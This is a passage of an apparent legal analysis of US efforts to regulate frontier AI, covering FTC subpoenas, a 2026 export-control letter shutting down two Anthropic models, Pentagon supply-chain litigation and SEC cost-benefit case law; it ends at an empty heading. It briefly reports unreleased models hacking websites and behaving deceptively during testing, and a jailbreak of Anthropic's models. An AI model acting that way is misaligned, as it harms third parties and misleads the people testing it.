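The FTC had a firmer basis for its "click-to-cancel" rule, which required companies to make a subscription as easy to cancel as to start. It issued the rule under section 18, which Congress wrote in 1975 for rules on unfair or deceptive practices. Section 18 requires more steps than ordinary notice and comment. The FTC must publish an advance notice, have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and hold a hearing at which interested parties can question witnesses on disputed facts. If a rule would affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, the FTC must also publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives with its proposal.

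The FTC had first estimated a smaller effect and skipped the preliminary analysis. The hearing officer found that the cost would exceed $100 million, but the agency published only a final analysis, alongside the finished rule. On 8 July 2025, six days before most of the rule would have applied, the Eighth Circuit set it aside in full. The judges held that companies had lost the chance to argue about alternatives while the FTC could still change its mind. They did not question the FTC's power to regulate subscriptions, so the agency could start again, but the first attempt had lasted from 2019 to 2024.

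If the FTC issued an AI rule under section 6(g), a developer could challenge it in a Texas court of its choice, where the rule would face Judge Brown's reasoning. Section 18 is safer, but a rule under it would take several years and require a hearing at which OpenAI's lawyers could question the government's experts. The FTC did better on subscriptions, where Congress had been specific. A 2010 law on online subscriptions carries its own penalties, and Amazon settled a case under it for $2.5 billion in September 2025.

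### The 2026 subpoenas

The FTC has no AI rule to enforce, so it has begun with an investigation. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the investigation began in the summer. The FTC first acknowledged it on 30 September, a day after the companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

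On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena it can issue before filing a case. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Unreleased models had hacked websites during testing, and some had behaved deceptively. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands (Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

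The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception claim, since it would need them to compare what the companies promised with what they did. The hacked websites fit an unfairness claim better, because their owners had bought nothing and relied on no promise.

A company is unlikely to stop an FTC demand by arguing that section 5 does not cover AI safety. It must first ask the FTC to withdraw the demand, and if it then refuses to comply, the agency has to go to court. Since 1950 judges have enforced such demands if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the request is not too indefinite and the documents are reasonably relevant. Arguing that the demand is retaliatory is a better defence. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, because it was probably punishment for the group's reporting.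 Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, but to use this defence it would have to prove that its speech was the reason. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

If the FTC finds a violation, it can bring a case before its own administrative judge and order the company to stop the practice, or ask a federal court for an injunction. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5, because penalties apply to breaches of rules and earlier orders. A company facing penalties may now have a right to a jury. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FTC cannot use its injunction power to make companies repay customers. The agency can still seek refunds for dishonest or fraudulent conduct, but the process is slower.

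The FTC gets most of its influence from settlements. Companies often accept orders that last 20 years and include regular outside assessments. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years, after its cameras had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. A similar order could make Anthropic or OpenAI pay an independent evaluator to test each new model, and the company would face penalties for breaking it. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. But the order would bind only the company that signed it, so the FTC could not use it to license models or set a testing standard for Google or Meta. If the company refused to settle, the agency would have to show a judge that each requirement was reasonably related to the violation.

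In October the President's Super Intelligence Force, co-chaired by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, announced that all AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. An announcement creates no legal duty unless a statute supports it. The most obvious candidate is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which the abandoned reporting rule relied on.

### Whether the major questions doctrine reaches enforcement

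An agency that cannot issue a rule may try to reach the same result by suing one company on a legal theory that every other company will then have to respect. Lawyers disagree about whether the major questions doctrine applies to such suits. Capozzi (2026), in *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine*, argues that it does, in response to a 2024 article by Todd Phillips and Beau Baumann, who would limit the doctrine to rulemaking. Capozzi is the solicitor general of Missouri, which often sues federal agencies.

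Capozzi mainly argues that an agency interprets its statute, and can stretch the words, when it sues as well as when it writes a rule. If the doctrine applied only to rules, agencies would have a reason to prefer lawsuits. The public would then lose the chance to comment, and companies could be liable for conduct that nobody had called illegal at the time. In his example, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress in 2021 that only legislators could really deal with crypto exchanges, and the agency later sued crypto companies under securities laws from the 1930s.

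Capozzi's precedents are less convincing than this argument. In 1897 the Supreme Court refused to let the railroad regulator enforce a freight rate because Congress had not clearly given it the power to set rates. In 1958 the Court held that the State Department could not deny a passport to a suspected Communist. Both cases involved agency action against particular parties, but the second depended on the freedom to travel, and Capozzi concedes that the courts may have applied only "a variant" of the major questions doctrine. Federal judges in New York rejected the argument in the crypto cases. One ruled in 2023 that the industry was too small a part of the economy for the doctrine to apply, and another ruled in 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission was only applying existing law to particular facts.

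The Supreme Court has never limited the major questions doctrine to formal rules. It blocked the eviction ban, which was an emergency order, and three justices applied the doctrine to the President's tariffs. It would be odd to exempt a claim to vast power because the agency made it in a complaint against one company. The better test is how much the agency's theory would cover if the agency won. An agency that sues a developer for lying about its safety tests claims no new power, whatever the developer's size. If the FTC argued that releasing any powerful model without outside testing is unfair, it would be asking a judge to adopt the example rule, and the developer could fairly raise every objection it would raise against the rule.

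Phillips and Baumann's position is somewhat persuasive in ordinary cases because a lawsuit has limited stakes. The FTC must prove an injury with evidence, and the judge's decision binds only the parties. Those limits weaken once other companies treat the result as law, as the agency usually hopes they will.

### The example rule under each statute

Under the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department could keep the threshold of 10^26 operations, because it has wide discretion over whom to question and would not need to show that every model above the threshold is dangerous. The duty to *pass* the tests would be the first to fail in court, because the power to obtain information does not include the power to forbid a release. The requirement to use an approved evaluator would probably fail next. A developer could argue that the power to require reports of tests it has run does not extend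 to making it pay an outsider to run new ones. The remaining rule would be close to the 2024 proposal. Developers would have to send in their test results before release but could then ignore them.

The Commerce Department has no power under the FTC Act, so the FTC would have to issue the rule itself under section 18. That section requires the FTC to define the unfair practice "with specificity" and then lets it add requirements to prevent the practice. In 1979 an appeals court threw out an FTC rule for vocational schools because the agency had instead listed the refunds and disclosures it wanted and called any failure to provide them unfair. Defining the unfair practice as "releasing a model that has not passed an approved test" would repeat that mistake. The FTC would first need to identify the harmful conduct, perhaps releasing a model that readily helps strangers break into computer networks,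 and then present testing as a way to prevent it.

A court reviewing an FTC rule would strike down the training-compute threshold first. The number of operations used in training does not itself injure anyone, and the developer of a mediocre chatbot slightly above the threshold could show that its release was unlikely to cause harm. The FTC could instead define the covered models by their dangerous abilities, but it would then have to prove that releases of such models are prevalent in an industry with a handful of leading firms.

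A deception case would concern only whether the developer's claims were honest and would not make testing compulsory. It could still matter for the companies that promised the White House they would hire safety auditors. If one of them told business customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC could sue it under section 5 without any new rule.

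## National-security orders against AI companies and the courts

In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two AI models that were already on sale. Neither the FTC Act nor the Defense Production Act would clearly have allowed this. The department relied on export-control law, where Congress has removed most of the grounds on which companies normally sue. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had used a different national-security power against Anthropic as one of its suppliers, and courts have issued two conflicting rulings in that dispute.

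### What export-control law takes away from a challenger

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts the department's work under the Act, except for penalties, from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, adjudication and judicial review.

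This exemption rules out two of the four usual arguments against an agency. A court cannot strike down an export order because the department skipped public comment, which the law does not require, or because the order is arbitrary and capricious. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its authority under the Act or violated the Constitution.

The argument that an agency went beyond its statute is much harder to win without the APA. Roberts based courts' duty to find a statute's best reading on section 706 of the APA, which does not apply to export orders. For those orders, courts instead ask whether the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a clear and specific prohibition. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit applied this test to a claim by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the department had put on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company argued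 that the Act did not cover human rights abuses, but the court found the department's reading at least plausible and refused to suspend the listing. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

Constitutional claims remain stronger, since the government may not use export controls to punish a company for its speech. But judges tend to accept the executive's account of a security threat, and some of the evidence may be classified. An order to one company can also end before any court rules on it, as the order to Anthropic did.

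### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. He had pulled an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American developers back against Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The draft would have asked developers to share models with the government up to 90 days before release, and the signed order cut this to up to 30 days. Agencies had 60 days to design a classified benchmarking process, and the National Security Agency would make the final decision on which models it covered. The order disclaimed any power to require licences and did not specify what would happen to a developer that declined to take part.

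Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to provide Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. This was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a stated item or transaction. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

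The two sides disagree about how dangerous the models were. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary about it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. The department did not publish its evidence or the letter, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on 16 June.

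The first lawsuit came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside. *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (MLex, 2026) lists claims under the Export Control Reform Act, the 1977 emergency-powers Act and the APA, and a request for a preliminary injunction. The export statute's exemption is an obstacle to the APA claim. Legion could argue that the exemption does not cover an order that falls outside the statute, but any challenger could say the same, and the exemption would then mean very little.

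The government lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, restoring public access to Fable 5. Legion no longer needed an urgent injunction, and the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could respond that the department could send the same letter again at any time. The press had reported no ruling in the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225), by early December, so the legality of the June letter remains unsettled.

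### Whether using a model is an export

Under the Act, an export includes sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country (which lawyers call a deemed export). Whether the June letter fits either part depends on what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting.

Export law applies most clearly to the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a full copy of the model. Giving a foreign engineer access to the weights is probably a release of technology. But customers never receive the weights, which stay on servers Anthropic controls, so a rule about weights would mostly affect Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein notes that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

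Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to say a model is released to ordinary customers, who only send a prompt and get an answer. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that neither a brief look at an item nor the mere possibility of access counts as a release, because neither reveals the technology. The Bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

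The department's best answer is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. If enough queries can extract a model's abilities, access resembles a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay replies that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. That comparison helps Legion but is not decisive, since distillation may be much easier than reconstructing a program. A bigger difficulty for the department is that the government publicly complained about a jailbreak, not distillation. Under the APA, a court would hold the department to the reasons it gave at the time, but the exemption may free it to defend the letter with a better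 reason.

A model's answers might also be exports themselves. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for certain hacking tools, and a user clearly receives the model's answers. But the June letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers. To justify banning all foreign use because some answers might be controlled, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagree about whether they did.

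The provisions cited in the letter raised further legal problems. Section 744.22 of the regulations covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It is hard to apply to a Canadian programmer working on legal software, and the department did not explain in the letter which military uses the models served. The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is more useful to the department because it allows interim controls on emerging technology and mentions informing a person that a licence is required. But it applies to technologies identified through an interagency process that must include public notice and comment, and a challenger could question whether the department had ever put Anthropic's models through that process.

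In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. One chamber's vote is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, but it shows that the department's interpretation was not the common one.

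If a court simply looked for the best reading of the Act, Legion would probably win on the question of customers. The outcome is much less certain under the test applied in Changji Esquel, because the Act's definition only lists what an export "includes", and Rozenshtein, a critic of the order, thinks the government's theory is at least plausible on its face. The department could also amend its regulations, without a comment period, to treat remote access as a release, which would leave only the statute in dispute. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, but a control on what foreigners may use fits the foreign-affairs exception that Kavanaugh proposed in the tariff case better than a tax on imports did.

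The 1977 emergency-powers Act would have been a poor substitute. The Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but its Berman Amendment protects the exchange of "informational materials". Legion argues that this protection covers a language model and its answers.

### The supply-chain designation in two courts

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services.

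After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal letters followed on 4 March. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* describes two, each relying on a different statute. Challenges under one of these statutes, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue there and bring its other claims in a federal district court in California.

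| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| The Pentagon's evidence | Implausible and probably a pretext | Ample |
| Constitution | Retaliation for speech, and no fair hearing | No breach |
| Outcome | Designation and contractor ban set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

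Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, such as hidden malicious code, and not at a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. It later conceded that the company had no access to the model once it was running on military systems, and argued instead that Anthropic could send a poisoned update, which any AI supplier could do.

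The procedure was also faulty. The statute requires a written finding that no less intrusive measure would do. Hegseth stated that conclusion, but Lin found nothing to show that anyone had considered the alternatives. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, produced it instead. His four-page memorandum came one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. A day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is odd if the Pentagon suspected the company of sabotage. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

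The judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, still thinks she gave too little weight to the military's problem. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company on which the military depends cannot keep control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason to stop buying from Anthropic, but it does less to explain why Hegseth barred contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work, an order the government did not try to defend in court.

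In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion. It weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an armed conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September Judge Katsas, who had also written the Changji Esquel opinion, and Judge Rao ruled for the Pentagon over Judge Henderson's dissent. They held that the department had ample support for treating Claude in its own or its contractors' systems as a risk the statute covers (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

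The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference. Section 3252 is about adversaries, and a reader can reasonably doubt that an American contractor with a security clearance is one. The 2018 Act covers sabotage or manipulation by anyone. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to narrower threats. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that contractors can no longer tell what makes them a risk. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because both courts were considering the actions of the same officials over the same few days.

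Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the panel gave the Secretary nearly unchecked power over contractors without requiring any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not acted on the petition by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 Act, while Lin's ruling bars the wider boycott.

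Only part of Lin's ruling would help a company challenge an export order. Her findings about the thin memorandum, the missing alternatives and the shifting explanations mostly came under the APA, which does not apply to export orders. She entirely rejected only one claim, that the President had acted without any legal authority, and a challenger to an export order would have to rely on a closely related claim. The retaliation argument would still be available. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and Anthropic could use such remarks to argue that the export control had the same motive. Legion would have a harder time making that argument, because the government was not punishing it for anything it had said.

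### Do limits on rulemaking lead to secret orders?

Some commentators attribute the June letter to a gap in the law. Just Security argues that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may be left with only private, one-off directives. Martijn Rasser, a former executive at two AI start-ups, makes a fuller case in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). He argues that the government has some ability to evaluate models but no law designed for acting on what it finds, so in an emergency it uses whatever statute is available.

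The example rule shows how strongly an agency could be tempted to present a domestic safety rule as an export control. Suppose the Commerce Department required an export licence before any model trained with more than 10^26 operations was available to foreigners, and granted licences only to models that had passed an approved evaluator's tests. Almost every large developer sells to the whole world, so nearly all of them would have to take the tests. The department would not have to take public comments or publish a cost estimate, and a court could not review its reasons. Each time a court struck down an openly domestic rule, the export version would become more attractive, particularly if the Supreme Court exempted foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine.

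There are good objections to this argument as an account of what happened in June 2026. The exemption that allowed a secret letter would also have allowed an equally fast public rule for every developer. The Biden administration had published export controls on model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew them that May because it thought they stifled innovation. The Trump administration had also disclaimed any licensing power ten days before the letter. The absence of general rules that June was therefore due more to the President's policy than to judges.

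Orders against a single company are also much easier to challenge as retaliation than general rules, because the company can point to rivals the government left alone. Anthropic's victory in California rested largely on how personal and hurried the government's decision was. Litigation may therefore push the government towards general rules as well as away from them. Even with a complete AI statute, the government would sometimes need to act against one model within hours, so emergency orders do not prove that rulemaking has failed.

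Rasser proposes a new review agency, which critics expect the industry to capture. He answers that the June shutdown already looked like capture, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to it with no independent check. Amazon's investment in Anthropic complicates his account of a rival causing harm, but the lack of an independent check is a fair criticism whoever made the report.

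Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, expects the courts to settle what happened to Fable and wants better lawyers working on it. He said such suits probably would not make all AI regulation impossible, and that he prefers to regulate the laboratories as organisations rather than their models (thezvi, *The Once And Future Fable #5*). An audit of a company's safety procedures would avoid the argument over exports, but it would not let the government stop a particular dangerous release.

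### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so users do receive the technology, and the weakness in the government's case against Anthropic does not apply. But the export regulations exclude technology and software that the developer has made freely available to the public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that even the 2025 rule on weights did not cover published models. The department's power is therefore clearest over weights that a company keeps secret and almost nonexistent once they are published.

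The department could try to act before publication by removing the exclusion for powerful models, as it has done for some encryption software. The change would not need public comment. Developers would object that the government was licensing publication, citing rulings from around 2000 that treated source code as protected speech. An essay in Lawfare argues that model weights are different because they only instruct a machine, whereas programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. Courts have not settled the question, and the answer could determine whether any control on publication survives.

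Export law does not restrict models made abroad. In July 2026 the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling American models, and the Treasury threatened sanctions (ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*). Sanctions could stop Americans from paying or contracting with such a company, but they would do little to stop free downloads, which the Berman Amendment might protect. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that amendment when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A 2019 order on foreign technology fits Chinese models better than it fit Fable because it was designed for imports from adversaries, but it rests on the same 1977 Act as the sanctions and so has the same limit.

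The government has more freedom over its own purchases. If the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the 2018 Act stands, the Pentagon could exclude a foreign open-weight model from its own and its contractors' systems without proving that the developer intended harm. Private companies could still use it elsewhere.

The gap matters more as open-weight models improve. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Lawfare, so a model with similar abilities might be available for download only a few months after an order like the one in June. The federal government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Seventy-seven companies and organisations have signed a letter, hosted by Microsoft (2026), against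 broad or premature restrictions. It argues that open models let many teams find and fix weaknesses, while a few closed ones create single points of failure. That is a reasonable case for publishing most models, but if a published model turns out to be dangerous, its developer cannot recall or repair the copies already in circulation.

In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the government little room to regulate open-weight models. Under current statutes, it has the least room after a model is published. The example rule would apply before release, while the developer still holds the only copy, but the department would need authority over domestic publication, which export law does not clearly provide.

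## Reasons, evidence and cost estimates in suits against financial regulators

Even if Congress plainly authorized the Commerce Department to require testing before an AI model's release, a developer could still defeat the testing rule by showing that the department had justified it badly. Under the APA, courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", which mostly means decisions without adequate reasons. *The Choice Between a Textual Approach and a Pragmatic Approach* (Pierce, 2026) traces this duty to give reasons back more than a century. The test that courts use today comes from a dispute about seat belts.

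### The seat-belt case

In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars, in stages from the 1982 models, with either airbags or automatic seat belts. It estimated that they could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under President Reagan, the department's road-safety agency repealed the order. The agency had expected 60% of new cars to have airbags, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly of a type that owners could detach and leave off. The agency concluded that the safety benefit might be too small to justify a cost of about $1 billion. Insurance companies sued.

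The insurers won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983), usually called *State Farm*. All nine justices agreed that the agency's main fault was not discussing an airbag requirement, which it could have adopted if owners would detach the belts and which it still considered effective. Five justices also thought the agency had dismissed the detachable belts too quickly. It had ignored that inertia would favour their use, since a driver who reattached an automatic belt once would stay protected until they detached it again. The other four, in an opinion by Justice Rehnquist, found the agency's explanation of that point imperfect but adequate.

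A court now checks four things:

1. The agency considered the factors that Congress made relevant, and none that Congress ruled out.
2. It examined the evidence and drew a rational connection from the facts to its choice.
3. It considered the obvious alternatives and explained why it rejected them, though it need not discuss every conceivable one.
4. It answered the significant comments, meaning those that challenge a basic premise of the rule or would require a change if they were true.

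Government lawyers cannot supply better reasons once the case is in court. An agency may act before the evidence is conclusive, but in *State Farm* the Supreme Court held that merely citing "substantial uncertainty" is not enough. The agency must explain the evidence it has and, usually, why it did not wait for more. The same test applies when an agency repeals a rule.

A judge can reject an agency's reading of its statute, but when the dispute is over the agency's reasons, the judge must uphold even a policy that seems unwise if the explanation is sound. Bolinder (2026) warns judges not to confuse the two questions, arguing that leniency about what a statute means brings back Chevron deference under another name, but that judges who have settled the meaning should be highly deferential about the agency's reasons.

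### Four rules from the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is a good test case because Congress requires it to consider whether a new rule will promote efficiency, competition and capital formation. Challengers have based many of their arguments on that duty.

In 2010 the SEC voted 3–2 to let shareholders who had held at least 3% of a company's voting power for three years put their own candidates for the board in the company's voting papers. Business groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011). Although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had told the SEC that recent election contests cost larger companies between $4 million and $14 million, the SEC made no estimate of its own. It suggested that directors might choose not to oppose a shareholder's candidate, but had no evidence that boards ever did so.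 It also assumed that contests would be frequent when it counted the savings on printing and postage but rare when it counted the costs. To show benefits, it relied on two studies that the judges found unpersuasive, and it discounted others, including one in which companies with dissident directors did 19% to 40% worse than their peers over two years.

In May 2023 the SEC required companies to report, every quarter, their day-to-day purchases of their own shares and the reasons for them. It worried that some executives buy back shares to raise their own pay. Nobody disputed that the SEC had the power to issue the rule. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2023), the Fifth Circuit rejected the challengers' claim that the SEC must quantify a rule's effects whenever it can, because Congress had told it only to "consider" them. But the SEC had said that it could not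 quantify many of the effects and asked the public for data, and the court faulted it for ignoring what it received. The challengers had pointed to databases on executive pay and to a British study that the SEC could have repeated with American figures. The court also found that the SEC had never shown that improperly motivated buybacks were a real problem. It gave the SEC 30 days to repair the rule, and struck the rule down that December after the SEC admitted that it could not do so.

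In *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC* (2024), the Fifth Circuit struck down a more expensive rule, holding that the SEC lacked the power to issue it. The rule would have required advisers to private funds, such as hedge funds and private-equity funds, to send investors quarterly statements, arrange audits and limit special terms for favoured investors, at an estimated cost of $5.4 billion. The industry also argued that the SEC's reasoning was poor, but the court did not rule on that argument.

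The SEC had relied on a provision of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act that protects "investors". The provision is in a section that mentions "retail customers" at least 30 times, while private funds mostly take money from institutions and the very rich. The SEC had also relied on its power to prevent fraud, but it had largely failed to define the fraud it meant to prevent. The FTC's rule for vocational schools failed in 1979 for much the same reason. The judges added that the SEC had observed misconduct by only about 0.05% of advisers. Their use of this evidence in a ruling about legal power suggests that a weak factual case can make judges more sceptical of a broad reading of an agency's powers.

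No court has ruled on whether the SEC's climate disclosure rule was lawful. In March 2024 the SEC told listed companies to report their climate risks and, in some cases, their greenhouse gas emissions. Challengers filed nine petitions within ten days, including one from 25 Republican attorneys general, according to ESG Today's *Court Orders SEC to Either Defend, Change or Repeal Climate Reporting Rules*. The SEC paused the rule that April. In March 2025, under President Trump, the agency stopped defending the rule, but it declined to repeal it and asked the Eighth Circuit to decide the case. If the court had struck down the rule, the SEC would have avoided the notice-and-comment process that a repeal requires.

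The Eighth Circuit refused and told the SEC to decide for itself whether to repeal, change or defend its climate disclosure rule (Bloomberg Government, *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them*, 2025). In May 2026 the SEC sent the White House a proposal to repeal the rule (Ballotpedia, *SEC moves to rescind 2024 climate disclosure rule*, 2026). Public pension managers objected that the disclosures contain valuable information they cannot always get elsewhere (Chemnick, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, 2026). The SEC will have to answer them, because the Supreme Court struck down a repeal in *State Farm*.

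### Which losses an agency can repair

An agency can correct poor reasoning, as the Department of Transportation did after *State Farm* by reconsidering the evidence and adopting a new standard. That standard required automatic protection in all new cars after a four-year phase-in from September 1986, according to a later Justice Department brief. A better economic analysis would not save the private fund rule, because the Fifth Circuit would still hold that Congress never authorised it.

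A ruling that faults only an agency's reasons can still end a rule in practice. The SEC had the power to reissue both the rule on shareholders' candidates and the buyback rule, and it reissued neither. An agency can repair its reasons only if its leaders still want the rule and have a year or two to do the work. The buyback ruling came less than a year before a presidential election that changed the SEC's leadership. With a rule on frontier models, the models and tests might also change so much while the Commerce Department gathered new evidence that the evidence would be out of date.

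### Does judicial review of cost estimates improve rules?

Critics argue that *Business Roundtable* requires regulators to produce numbers that nobody has. Guynn (2013), in *The Political Economy of Financial Rulemaking After Business Roundtable*, thinks the court went well beyond *State Farm* and gave the SEC little or no deference. Kraus and Raso (2013), in *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis*, ask why the SEC volunteered decades ago for what now looks like "a suicide mission". In 2015, John Coates, a Harvard law professor, examined six financial rules and concluded that nobody could estimate their effects both precisely and reliably. For example, the benefit of a rule that makes a banking crisis slightly less likely is the crises it prevents, and no one can observe how many those are.

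Economists argue that cost-benefit analysis suits finance unusually well. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, its best-known defenders in this field, point out that most effects of financial rules are monetary and produce plentiful data. They prefer a rough estimate that others can check to a regulator's unstated hunch.

The SEC's losses give the defenders more support than the critics admit. In the buyback case, the judges asked the SEC only to look at data it had requested. In the 2011 case, the SEC assumed frequent elections when estimating benefits and rare ones when estimating costs, a logical mistake it could have corrected without new data. The 2011 court's treatment of the studies is harder to defend, because the evidence conflicted and *State Farm* leaves the choice between imperfect studies largely to the agency. *The Long Road Back* (2012) argues that the rule in that case was clearly flawed,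 but probably not because of its cost-benefit analysis.

The Commerce Department has no general duty like the SEC's to consider efficiency and competition, and companies cannot sue to enforce the White House's requirement that it weigh costs against benefits. But its cost estimate becomes part of the record, and in the buyback case the Fifth Circuit cited the principle that a serious flaw in an analysis the agency relied on can make the rule unreasonable. The department might therefore do better to explain carefully why it cannot measure some effect than to publish a figure it cannot defend.

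### How often rules survive

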